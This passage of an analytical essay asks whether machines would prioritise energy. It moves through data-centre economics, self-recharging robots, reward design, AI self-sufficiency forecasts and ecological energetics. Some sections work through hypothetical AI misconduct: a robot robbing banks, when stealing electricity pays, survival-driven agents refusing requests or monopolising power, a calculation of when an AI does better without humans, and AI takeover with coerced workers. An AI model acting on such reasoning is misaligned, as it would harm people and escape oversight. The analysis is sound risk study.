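The costs of developing a model divide up similarly. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that energy made up 2–6% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, against 47–64% for computing hardware and 29–49% for research staff. For a larger group of leading models, they looked only at the hardware and energy for the final training run, and energy averaged 9% of that cost. Their data stop at the end of 2023, but newer prices don't suggest a larger share. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median rental price of $5.45 an hour in November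 for the newest generation of chips. One of these chips draws 2.1 kilowatts, so its electricity costs about 17 cents an hour, or 3% of the rental price.

Building the power supply costs more than those percentages might suggest, but still much less than the chips. For a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre, Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates $20 billion for chips and $10 billion for the facility. A gas power plant to run it would add about $3.5 billion. More recently, Epoch AI (2026) put the cost of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, at $58 billion for a planned 1,531 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

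### Cheap but hard to get

Energy's small share of the cost means that a machine would save little if electricity were free, but it doesn't measure how much the machine would lose if it had no electricity at all. Cottier and colleagues make this point themselves and warn that difficulties in securing power could hold up AI development.

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* identifies the availability of electricity as the main bottleneck. It attributes this to delays in connecting data centres, and the plants that supply them, to the grid, rather than to a shortage of energy. The median power plant's wait for a connection was less than 20 months in 2005 and later reached 55 months. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of two to four years for large transformers and close to seven for gas turbines. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered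 "Electrons" when asked what would do most to speed up the supply of compute.

The largest AI data centers now need as much power as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle as the largest in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are for capacity rather than actual use, and Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

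Van de Graaf notes in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), though, that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030, which would still leave nearly all electricity to other users. The shortage is therefore of power at a particular place and time.

When power is short, the shadow price of electricity can rise far above its market price. An owner whose H100 sits idle for lack of power loses $2.35 an hour in rental income. Running the chip for that hour takes 1.75 kilowatt-hours, so each missing kilowatt-hour is worth $1.34 to the owner, about 17 times the 8 cents it would cost. This helps explain why companies are willing to go to great trouble to secure power. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the developers of the largest proposed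 AI campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supplies.

But chips are hard to get too. In January 2026 C.C. Wei, the head of the chip manufacturer TSMC, told investors that companies running data centres had told him they started work on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). Wei had a commercial interest in this view, but there is independent support for it. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes shortages of both memory and TSMC's advanced wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. SemiAnalysis found contract prices for some kinds of memory heading for four or five times their level of a year before.

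The rise in H100 rents doesn't show whether chips or power is scarcer. A customer who rents an H100 gets a chip that is already plugged in, so a shortage of either would push up the rent. Opinions have also shifted quickly. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. It thought companies could probably get the chips and money but might not get the power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December 2025 Epoch AI had published an article arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

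The order also varies by country. Ireland's grid operator froze new data-centre projects in 2022 unless they could generate their own electricity, so a developer there would have had to think about power first, even with plenty of chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs and heard people describe energy as a "solved problem". Chinese companies have more trouble with chips, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That is 18% of the power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* credits Horinger with only 7% of its computing capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger could do about two and a half times as much work on the same electricity.

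An AI running any of these sites would do well to find out which input was short before seeking more power. In some places it would rank energy first, but only until the shortage ended. Such a temporary priority is much closer to a diver's concern for air when the tank is nearly empty than to a dominant drive.

### Using less instead of taking more

Even a machine that is short of power has an alternative to finding more, which is to get more work out of each joule, the basic unit of energy. Suppose its output is

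*Q* = *e* × *P*,

where *P* is the power it draws and *e* is the work it does per unit of energy. Raising either by 1% raises output by 1%, so the machine should work on whichever is easier to raise.

Omohundro gives a reason to expect efficiency to come first quite often. A system uses resources once to discover and install an efficiency improvement, then benefits from it for as long as it runs. Rewriting code also requires no permits or turbines. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, has already saved computing capacity in the company's data centres.

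So far, the builders of data centres have both added power and improved efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. At these rates, power grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year and computing by about 3.3, so computing per watt improves by a little over 40%. Extra power has therefore contributed more to the growth in computing than more efficient hardware has.

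Improvements in software efficiency may reverse that order. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen roughly 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is slightly faster than the growth in power at the record site. But GPT-2 was a small model, and efficiency may not have improved as much for the largest models.

If a machine becomes more efficient, for example by halving the electricity that each calculation takes, its total energy intake may or may not fall, depending on what else limits the machine.

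- If electricity was the limit and it has spare chips, it does twice as many calculations on the same electricity. Each extra joule now also does twice as much work, so the machine has more reason to want one.
- If chips were the limit, it cannot do more calculations, and its electricity use falls by half.
- If money was the limit and electricity was 6% of its costs, it saves 3%. It can afford about 3% more computing, so its electricity use still falls by nearly half.

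A better algorithm saves chips as well as electricity. If it halves the amount of both needed for each result, the machine may produce more than twice as many results and so use more energy overall. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and Van de Graaf raises it as a possibility for AI. A machine with a bounded task would finish sooner and use less energy.

Among human users, efficiency gains have curbed demand in some periods but not others. Electricity demand from American data centres grew by 24% between 2005 and 2010, then levelled off until 2015, mostly because computing and cooling became more efficient, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. More recently, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 matched leading systems at a fraction of the computing cost, which led some people to suggest that giant data centres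 might matter less, as CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* recounts. A little over a year after R1's release in January 2025, customers could hardly find an H100 chip to rent. R1 was only one influence on demand in that period, but cheaper computing clearly had not satisfied it.

### Buying, stealing and trading

Money is hard to rank because it can buy most of the other resources. A machine that doesn't yet know whether it will run short of chips, power or expert advice has good reason to collect money first and decide later what to buy. Omohundro says his chess robot would want computational power, and money for chess books and tutors. He imagines it breaking into computers and robbing banks, but not raiding a power station. That makes sense, because a computer it broke into would already be supplied with electricity.

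Money loses some of this advantage when sellers have nothing to deliver. An AI with a billion dollars might still wait years for a turbine, and in early 2026 it would have had trouble renting a large cluster of chips. In such a shortage, a place in the queue would be more useful to it than extra cash.

The low price of electricity gives even a machine without scruples a modest reason not to steal it, at least where it is for sale. At the prices above, stealing enough to run one H100 for a year would save about $1,200. A year of the chip's work is worth about $20,600 if the machine values it at the chip's rent. If being caught meant losing that work, stealing would be worthwhile only when the chance of being caught was below about 6%. Where electricity isn't for sale, the incentive to steal would be much greater, because the machine would gain the full value of an idle chip's work.

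Omohundro describes how a weaker system could use what he calls energy encryption to make trading with it more attractive than robbing it. The weaker system would scramble the energy it holds, such as collected starlight, so that only it had the key to make the energy usable again. If a stronger system attacked, the weaker one could destroy the key, leaving the attacker with nothing of use. Omohundro sketched the idea in a few sentences and didn't explain how to build it. The example still shows that the value of stolen energy depends on whether the thief can use it.

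### Very long horizons

The case for ranking energy first is stronger for a machine that plans over thousands or millions of years. Most of the shortages of 2026 would matter little to it, because it could wait out a seven-year delay for turbines and build its own chip factories. Money would matter less if it no longer depended on anyone it had to pay. It would still need matter and free energy, most of which lie beyond Earth. For this reason, Omohundro thought that a chess machine that planned far enough ahead would want to build a spaceship.

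Free energy also differs physically from matter. A machine can melt down an old chip and reuse the atoms, but it cannot turn all of its waste heat back into free energy. Better engineering could make the supply last longer. Omohundro points out that a reversible computation, whose steps can be run backwards to recover the input, need not in principle create any waste heat. Real machines would still lose some energy to friction, leaks and correcting errors.

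Energy intake would not become the main aim just because energy was the last limit. A machine that had to live on a fixed stock of fuel would do better to burn it slowly. But sunlight that nobody collects today is lost, so a long-lived machine would have a reason to build collectors early. Omohundro adds that moving first keeps rivals from taking the same resources. Collectors and energy storage both require matter, however, and after a certain point another tonne of storage would be worth more to the machine than another square kilometre of panels.

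## Machines that keep themselves powered, and what independence from humans would take

### The tortoises and their hutch

People designed machines to recharge themselves long before the robot vacuum cleaner. By December 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter was showing the press Elmer and Elsie, two small three-wheeled robots he called tortoises, which he and his wife Vivian had built at their house in Bristol. He borrowed the idea of self-feeding from animals, but he wired the behavior into the robots by hand.

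Each tortoise had a light sensor that always pointed in the same direction as the front wheel, a shell that detected bumps, two vacuum tubes and two motors. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes how the robot responded to three levels of light. In the dark the steering turned continuously and the robot wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering, so the robot drove towards the light at full speed. A bright light started the steering again at half speed, and the robot swerved away.

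Walter used the last response to send the robots back to a hutch, where he put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger. The lamp would repel a tortoise with a fresh battery. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifier would weaken, and it would respond to the lamp as if it were a moderate light. It would then drive into the hutch, where the charger would hold it still until the battery was full. With the amplifier back at full strength, the lamp would repel the tortoise again and it would leave. This behavior relied on a weakness in the electronics, and nothing in the steering circuit measured the battery or planned to refill it.

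There is little evidence that Grey Walter's robot tortoises ever managed to recharge themselves. According to Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, no record shows a tortoise completing the whole recharging cycle. A BBC newsreel said that Elsie returned to its hutch when its batteries began to fail, but Holland concludes from the film that someone had almost certainly disabled its steering to make it go straight. The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never had a charger. A restored tortoise and some modern replicas also failed to approach bright light on a low battery, though *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) suggests that finer adjustment might be all they need. Walter admitted that most of his robots, left alone, would run out of energy on the way to recharge.

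Robot vacuum cleaners now reliably do what Elsie was supposed to do, so Elsie failed because of its workmanship. But even as designed, the tortoise's energy drive was not dominant. Bumping into something made the circuit insensitive to light, so a tortoise with a failing battery would not respond to the hutch's light until it had worked itself free. Walter also wrote in his operating notes that the tortoise "seeks an optimum light, not a maximum", and he compared it to the ballcock that stops the water in a cistern at a set height.

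### Set levels and open-ended rewards

Regulation that keeps a quantity near a set level is homeostasis, and a designer can write it into a modern software agent in one line. As an illustration, let the strength of the drive to recharge be

*D* = (*H*\* − *H*)²,

where *H* is the present charge and *H*\* is the set level. If the set level is 100 and the charge is 60, *D* is 40², or 1,600. At a charge of 100 it is zero and the seeking stops. At 110 it would be back up to 100, which gives the agent a reason not to overcharge.

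Because of the square, the first units of charge are worth much more than the last. Suppose the agent can spend the next hour either adding ten units of charge or running an errand worth 400 on the same scale.

| Charge | *D* | Fall in *D* from ten more units | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 700 | Recharge |
| 70 | 900 | 500 | Recharge |
| 80 | 400 | 300 | Errand |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | Errand |
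| 100 | 0 | none | Errand |

The agent charges until it reaches 80 and then goes to work.

Another agent might get a reward that rises by 50 for every extra unit of energy, with no set level. Ten more units are always worth 500, which is more than the errand is worth, so the agent stays at the charger. When its battery is full, it has reason to look for a second one. If the designer had chosen 30 instead of 50, the agent would always choose the errand, even with its battery almost flat. An agent like this never has enough energy, but whether energy dominates its behaviour depends on the number the designer chose.

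A set level, *H*\*, protects well against hoarding, but it limits only the energy in store. An agent that doubles its computing has to draw twice the power to keep its battery at the same level. If it plans ahead, it may also want a spare generator to keep the charge from falling next winter, just as a machine with a long task may want a backup battery. A self-improving agent could also change *H*\* itself, so its designers would need a way to prevent that.

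### Survival as the objective

Some designers would go further and make staying in operation the whole point. Karagöz (2025), in *Energentic Intelligence*, proposes agents for places with no dependable power supply, whose central objective is to keep running. He judges a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by the energy it should bring in minus the energy it should use up:

expected surplus = *E*(in) − *E*(out).

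The best policy is the one that can go on longest before the running total of these surpluses falls below zero for good.

Karagöz tried this in a simulated grid where the available energy and the temperature vary from place to place. At each step the agent can move, compute or stay idle, and each choice has its own cost in energy and heat. The run ends if the agent uses up its energy or overheats. He compared three policies:

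- An agent that computed at a constant rate had failed by the fifth step.
- An agent that only gathered energy survived, but it did no computing.
- An agent trained to balance gathering, computing and temperature survived and did some computing along the way.

He trained the last one with a form of Q-learning, a method by which software learns which actions earn the most reward, and he designed the reward to favour safe levels of energy and temperature. He describes it as "an agent choosing to live" and stresses that nobody set it a task, but it learned to stay on because staying on earned the reward. Its energy drive was designed in, so it is no evidence of whether one would appear in a system trained to do something else.

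The experiment is also small. The policy comparison covers only about ten steps, and Karagöz gives neither the settings nor the number of runs, so nobody could repeat it exactly. He acknowledges that his model assumes agents can gather energy dependably and that it simplifies cooling. Slight changes in the starting energy or temperature could greatly change how long an agent lasted.

The agent that did nothing but gather energy deserves more attention than Karagöz gives it. If the aim is only to continue, that agent has already succeeded, and computing would just use energy and make it hot. Karagöz warns that such agents may "minimize activity indefinitely" to avoid risk, so one of the scores he proposes counts an energy surplus only while the agent is active. That is sensible, but it adds a second aim to survival. A machine that cared only about staying on might stay mostly inactive rather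 than keep expanding its power supply, at least once that supply was safe. So even a dominant drive to survive doesn't imply an ever-growing intake of energy.

Karagöz expects that a self-sustaining agent might refuse a request that threatened its power, or monopolise an energy source that others needed. He adds that the more people restrict the agent for their own safety, the less self-sustaining it becomes. Omohundro feared that such behaviour would arise by accident, but anyone who built this kind of agent at full scale would be creating it deliberately.

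People might still choose to build a machine that preserves itself. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists jobs for which designers might want one, including long space missions, military work in the deep sea and managing power grids over many years. A homeostatic drive would probably be enough for most of these jobs, and it would cause people far fewer problems.

### What a data centre's "own" supply would include

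Elsie's charger took its electricity from the mains, so even a tortoise that worked perfectly would have depended on power stations and the people who ran them. An AI model in a data centre is far more dependent, since the largest sites need as much power as a city. Someone has to fuel the generators or clean the solar panels, and repair the lines and transformers that carry power to the building. The chips overheat if the cooling fails. Fans, pumps and chips wear out, and the factories that make new ones depend on other factories and on mines.

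Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, proposed a demanding test of independence in January 2026. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if its AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots as well as the software.

Cotra writes that AI systems running on anything like today's hardware would have to operate swarms of robots to maintain the power infrastructure and buildings just to avoid powering down. To grow, they might at first fit extra copies of themselves onto the same chips by making their code more efficient. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power sources for them.

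Her test also depends on what people have handed over. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if human crews still do the work and no robots are in place, it could lose power once the crews are gone. Legal ownership would help even less. An AI that owned a gas plant would still rely on whoever drills for the gas and makes the turbine blades.

As Bostrom noted, software that can copy itself does not need to keep any one building powered. But it must still run somewhere, and every place it could run currently depends on much the same power grids, chip factories and repair crews.

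### How long independence might take

Yamakawa tried to estimate how far off self-sufficiency is. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself without people, including self-repair, spare parts supply, sensing, communication and self-replication. A sustainable energy supply is only one of the 21. Energy efficiency and resource acquisition are listed separately.

He then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each technology in four situations: with people helping on the spot, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. He did this five times, three with versions of ChatGPT and two with Google's Gemini.

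In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. With full human support, many of the technologies might take several decades. For AI working alone on Earth, the estimates in two of these runs were a century or more for many items. In the other two, they were between several decades and a century for nearly everything except self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, mainly because of the hardware.

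The second Gemini run reversed the order. It rated space without people as the easiest situation, with most technologies at 2.5, which would mean a few decades. Yamakawa looked for reasons this could be right, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulations, but such reasons are easy to find for almost any answer. The simplest explanation for opposite rankings from the same model is that the ratings are unreliable.

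Agreement among the other four runs adds little support for the estimate. The models' ratings were not based on measurements, and the models had probably been trained on much the same books and websites, so the ratings may only reflect a common opinion. The list itself came largely from conversations with ChatGPT. The figure of a century also depends partly on the scale, on which the highest rating, 5, means "over a century". That rating would cover both a problem expected to take 150 years and one considered nearly impossible.

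Yamakawa warns against placing too much trust in these predictions and notes that the models left out how much self-improving AI might speed up the research. His study is useful as a list of what independence involves, but its dates are too unreliable to use.

Human forecasters also disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought this more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

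Cotra and Lee differ most about robots. Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and Cotra suspects they aren't very useful mainly because their "brains" are poor, in which case better AI would soon make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and heals when cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week may not be worth building, however clever its software. Lee had watched a company's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why.

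Knowledge is another difficulty. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on such knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could rediscover what was missing by experiment.

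Lee also expects automation to leave the last few per cent of the work to people. A specialised robot may do 99% of a job while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to it or repairing it. Those people would have to be wherever the work is, for example at a mine in Chile if AI needs a mineral from it.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't object, but nobody seems to have counted. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people it needs, and track the number over time. The results would be better evidence than any of these forecasts, including hers.

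### Whether dependence would protect people

If AI needs tens of millions of people, it might seem that people have little to fear from an AI that wants to stay on. Such an AI would know that humans generate its electricity and make its chips, so harming them would endanger itself. Its easiest course would be to earn money, honestly or not, and pay its server bills, which would give it an interest in human society continuing. Cotra accepts the central point, that AI systems would also destroy themselves if they wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient.

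The reply is that an AI would not need a complete industrial system in advance, only enough confidence that existing equipment would last until it had built replacements. Solar panels can work for about 30 years, and well-kept chips might last for decades. If people were gone, the AI could also use their share of the electricity and spare parts. It would not have to compete on price while rebuilding industry, so it could use slower and simpler ways of making chips than any company would accept today.

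The strength of this reply depends on the equipment. A power grid needs constant attention and might fail within days or weeks if everyone who ran it disappeared. A solar panel wired directly to a computer needs no grid, but the system can run only until an essential part wears out and can't be replaced. Suppose restarting chip production takes 20 years. Panels that last 30 years are enough, but if the chips last only 10, or the repair robots only 2 and nothing can make new ones, the system stops long before the factories open. Lee's doubts about robots and undocumented knowledge therefore count against this reply as well.

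The two sides are partly arguing about probabilities, and a simple calculation shows how they fit together. Imagine an AI that cares about nothing except staying in operation. With people around, there is a probability *r* that they will switch it off. Without them, there is a probability *q* that it can keep itself going. It does better without people only if

*q* > 1 − *r*.

If *r*, the chance of being switched off, is 5%, *q* has to be above 95%, and no AI today comes close. If *r* were 60%, *q* would only have to be above 40%. Dependence on humans therefore protects well against an AI that expects to be left running, but less well against one that expects to be shut down. The calculation leaves out the AI's option of lowering *r*, for instance by being useful, and every aim except survival. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, might accept a high risk of breaking down later in return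 for more computing now.

An AI that needed people would have good reason to keep them alive, but it might still deny them their freedom. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it while still depending on humans for important physical work. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, though he doubts they would put up with it. Tens of millions of workers could bargain or strike, but Cotra worries that an AI that needed only a few thousand might get by with willing or coerced helpers.

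Yamakawa suggests that humanity could keep AI dependent by delaying the technologies that would make it self-sufficient, and so use human physical abilities as a bargaining chip for longer. He also warns that an AI intent on its own survival might treat the delay as a reason for conflict.

Delaying AI's independence from humans would also require overcoming commercial pressure. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because automation would be faster and cheaper. If she is right, firms may replace most of the people who keep AI running, whether or not any AI is driven to become independent of them.

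## Natural selection and energy intake in biology

The premise that systems which take in more energy outlast and outgrow others comes from biology, where it has a long history and several versions. Its best-known proponents attached conditions to it, which readers may not learn about if they encounter the premise only in arguments about machines.

### From Boltzmann to Lotka

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wrote in 1886 that animals struggle for low entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth (quoted in Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*). He said they do not struggle for raw materials, since air, water and soil are abundant, or for energy as such, since every object contains plenty of it as heat. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out, and the more it has spread, the less work it can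 do. A lukewarm pond holds an enormous amount of heat, but a frog cannot live on it. The frog needs flies, whose energy is still concentrated enough to use. In the terms used so far, Boltzmann was saying that animals struggle for free energy.

He dismissed raw materials too quickly. A cactus in full sun may be short of water, and algae in a bright lake may run out of phosphorus. More sunlight would do little for either, just as more electricity does little for a data centre that is waiting for chips.

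Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, turned Boltzmann's remark into a principle. He reasoned that the advantage must go to the organisms best at capturing available energy and directing it "into channels favorable to the preservation of the species". A plant that captured a lot of sunlight but used none of it to survive or set seed would have no advantage.

If living things already use all the energy within reach, a better competitor can only take it from others. But if some energy is unused, organisms that can reach it will spread and the total in use will rise, as when moss grows on bare rock that the sun had only warmed. The total can also rise if living matter turns over faster. Lotka calculated that the annual food crop of the United States could feed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers took two harvests a year, the same fields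 could feed twice as many people, with no more crop standing at any one time.

Alfred Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the energy flux through living nature as a whole, "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". Energy flux here means the available energy that passes through the system in a given time. Lotka did not claim that every organism would come to take in as much energy as it could.

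Lotka also did not claim to have proved that evolution must go this way. Selection can only act on the variants that arise, and he thought it only probable that variants able to increase the flux would eventually arise. He also admitted that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" still had to be worked out. This gap is serious because, until the constraints are specified, a defender of the principle can explain away any organism that uses little energy by supposing that some constraint held it back.

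Biologists have since identified many constraints. *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems* (Glazier, 2024) lists gut capacity, the risk of injury, parasites, competitors and fear of predators, among others. Size also limits energy use, because a large body has little surface area for its volume and so loses heat slowly. A steer that used energy as fast per gram as a mouse would need a surface hotter than boiling water to get rid of the heat.

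### Power and efficiency

Lotka said little about how using energy quickly relates to using it efficiently. In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton studied this, starting with a pulley that has a basket on each end of the rope. Suppose rocks in the upper basket lift coal out of a mine in the lower one. If the rocks are far heavier than the coal, the coal rises fast, but there isn't much of it, and most of the energy turns into heat when the rocks hit the bottom. If the two loads are almost equal, each trip brings up plenty of coal but takes a very long time. The most coal per hour comes up with a load somewhere between these extremes.

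Odum and Pinkerton put the best efficiency at 50%. Glazier corrects this to 61.8%, which is right for baskets that start from rest, but at 50% the machine would still deliver about 96% of its maximum output.

The 50% figure is exact for an electrical source. A 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm, connected to a device (the load) with a resistance of *R* ohms, produces a current of 10/(1 + *R*) amps. The useful power is the current squared times *R*. The efficiency is the share of the power drawn that reaches the load, or *R*/(1 + *R*).

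| Load | Current | Power drawn | Power reaching the load | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms (short circuit) | 10 A | 100 W | 0 W | 0% |
| 1 ohm | 5 A | 50 W | 25 W | 50% |
| 9 ohms | 1 A | 10 W | 9 W | 90% |

The 1-ohm load receives 25 watts, the most that any load can. The 9-ohm load wastes much less but receives only 9 watts. The battery gives up energy fastest in a short circuit, when all 100 watts turn into heat inside it and none does any work. So a system that maximises its useful power does not maximise its energy intake, since the circuit with the 1-ohm load draws only half as much power as the short circuit.

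Which load is better depends on whether someone keeps the battery charged. If someone does, the 1-ohm load gets nearly three times as much work done every hour as the 9-ohm load. If the battery holds 100 watt-hours and nobody will recharge it, the 1-ohm load runs for two hours and receives 50 watt-hours, while the 9-ohm load runs for ten hours and receives 90.

Odum later named the idea the maximum power principle. It holds that the systems that prevail work at the peak of the curve, where useful power is greatest and efficiency is only moderate. Like Lotka, he and Pinkerton made an exception for scarcity, writing that higher efficiency is best where raw materials are limited.

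Glazier found only a few clear examples of this trade-off in biology and many cases in which speed and efficiency rise together. One reason is that an animal has to spend part of its food on staying alive. If it needs 10 units a day for that and absorbs 20, half is left for growth. If it absorbs 40, three quarters is left, so it grows both faster and more efficiently. Digestion tends to have the opposite effect, because an animal absorbs a smaller share of the energy in food that passes through its gut faster. Water fleas show both effects. When they get more food, they absorb a smaller share of it but put a larger share of what they absorb into growth and offspring.

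### Abundance and scarcity

The two loads on the battery did not have to compete. To see what happens when a big eater and a thrifty one share a habitat, let *N* be the number of individuals of one type and *E* the energy available around them. Their numbers then change at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*cE* − *m*).

Each individual takes in energy at the rate *cE*, needs *m* to stay alive, and puts the rest into offspring. If *cE* is less than *m*, the population shrinks. Type A, with *c* = 2 and *m* = 10, takes in energy faster than type B, with *c* = 1 and *m* = 3. A takes in just enough to stay alive when *E* is 5, and B does when *E* is 3.

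| Available energy *E* | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 |

In a newly opened habitat with plenty of energy, A spreads faster. As both populations grow, they use up the energy, and once *E* falls below 7, B grows faster. B keeps increasing until *E* reaches 3, which is too little for A, so A dies out. Each A takes in twice as much energy as each B throughout, even while A is declining.

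The ecologist David Tilman developed this kind of reasoning into R\* theory (pronounced "R star"). A species' R\* is the level of a scarce resource at which its population holds steady. If several species compete for a single scarce resource under steady conditions, the one with the lowest R\* should displace the others, because it can draw the resource down below the level they need to survive. In the example, R\* is *m*/*c*. A species can lower its R\* by needing less of the resource or by getting better at finding it. A third type with *c* = 4 and *m* = 10 would break even at 2.5 and drive out B, so being good at capturing energy also helps when energy is scarce, provided the ability doesn't take too much energy to maintain.

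The same model helps to show that Lotka's principle predicts a rise in the total energy flux through organisms, not in each individual's intake. Suppose 1,000 units of energy enter the habitat each day and 100 × *E* units escape unused. When the habitat is empty, *E* settles at 10. If only A is present, *E* settles at 5, so 500 units escape and A captures the other 500, enough for 50 individuals at 10 units each. If B takes over, *E* settles at 3, so 300 units escape and B captures 700, enough for about 233 individuals at 3 units each. The total flux has risen by 40%, as Lotka would expect, while each individual's intake has fallen by 70%.

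Predators can reverse the result. If they kill both types at an extra rate of 6, the break-even points become 8 for A and 9 for B, and A wins. The predators keep numbers down, which leaves more energy for the survivors and favors the big eater. Glazier proposes something similar for animals of different sizes. Small animals die young more often, so they would seldom fill their habitat and would do best by using energy fast. Large, well-protected animals would run short of energy more often and do best by using it efficiently. He says this hypothesis needs more testing.

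Lotka had reached much the same conclusion in an addendum to his 1922 paper. He wrote that when the energy supply is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses it most economically. Economy still helps if the supply can grow, but between two equally economical species, the one better at drawing on new sources should win.

Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, compared R\* with the rule that the species with the highest energy intake wins. They noted that simple models favour R\* and that it has impressive experimental support, nearly all of it from microbes. They then simulated trees that competed for both nutrients and light and could divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood. The winning trees had neither the lowest R\* nor the highest energy intake. This is only a simulation result, but it is a reason not to rely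 on either rule where organisms need several resources at once and have to build a body to get them.

### Whether organisms really maximise power

Some writers have proposed Lotka's principle as a fourth law of thermodynamics. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, examines this proposal by going back to Lotka's papers and the scientific debates of his time. He points out that Lotka consistently wrote about available energy, which engineers now call exergy, and that Lotka's first footnote refers to Boltzmann's 1886 paper.

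Sciubba also compared the principle with two later ideas, that systems produce entropy as fast as possible and that they produce as little as possible. He found that it could be restated in either form, but only by adding strict conditions, which differ between the two. So without more information about a system, Lotka's principle can't be used to predict whether it will use its energy quickly or conserve it. Sciubba still thought Lotka's reasoning was correct.

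Bettencourt has fewer reservations in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*. He reads Lotka as equating fitness with the ability to obtain energy from the environment, and says the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. It does follow from those laws that an organism without usable energy will die, but not that one with more energy will have more descendants, as the case of type A shows.

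Hall and McWhirter defend a more careful form of the maximum power principle. They argue that selection rewards only the useful energy that an organism absorbs and spends on survival and reproduction, not all the energy it captures or dissipates. This avoids most of the counterexamples but risks making the principle nearly true by definition. If "useful" energy just means energy that leads to more offspring, organisms that get more of it necessarily leave more offspring. The principle is informative only if researchers measure useful power separately and then check whether it predicts which organisms reproduce.

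Their review contains little evidence of that kind. Hall has written that Odum "never really tested" the principle and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible. The closest thing to a test in the review is a study in which Hall and two colleagues measured photosynthesis and respiration at different altitudes in the Luquillo forest of Puerto Rico. Warm lowland trees capture a lot of energy but also burn a lot, and trees near the cloudy summit do little of either. As the researchers had predicted, the surplus was greatest in between, at about 800 metres. This result supports the idea that useful power peaks at intermediate conditions. But the study compared forests at different altitudes, and testing what selection favours would mean comparing neighbouring trees to see whether those with a larger surplus left more seedlings.

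Hall and McWhirter also cite research on winding streams as evidence that drainage networks develop in a way that maximises power. Even if they do, natural selection cannot be the explanation, because streams do not reproduce.

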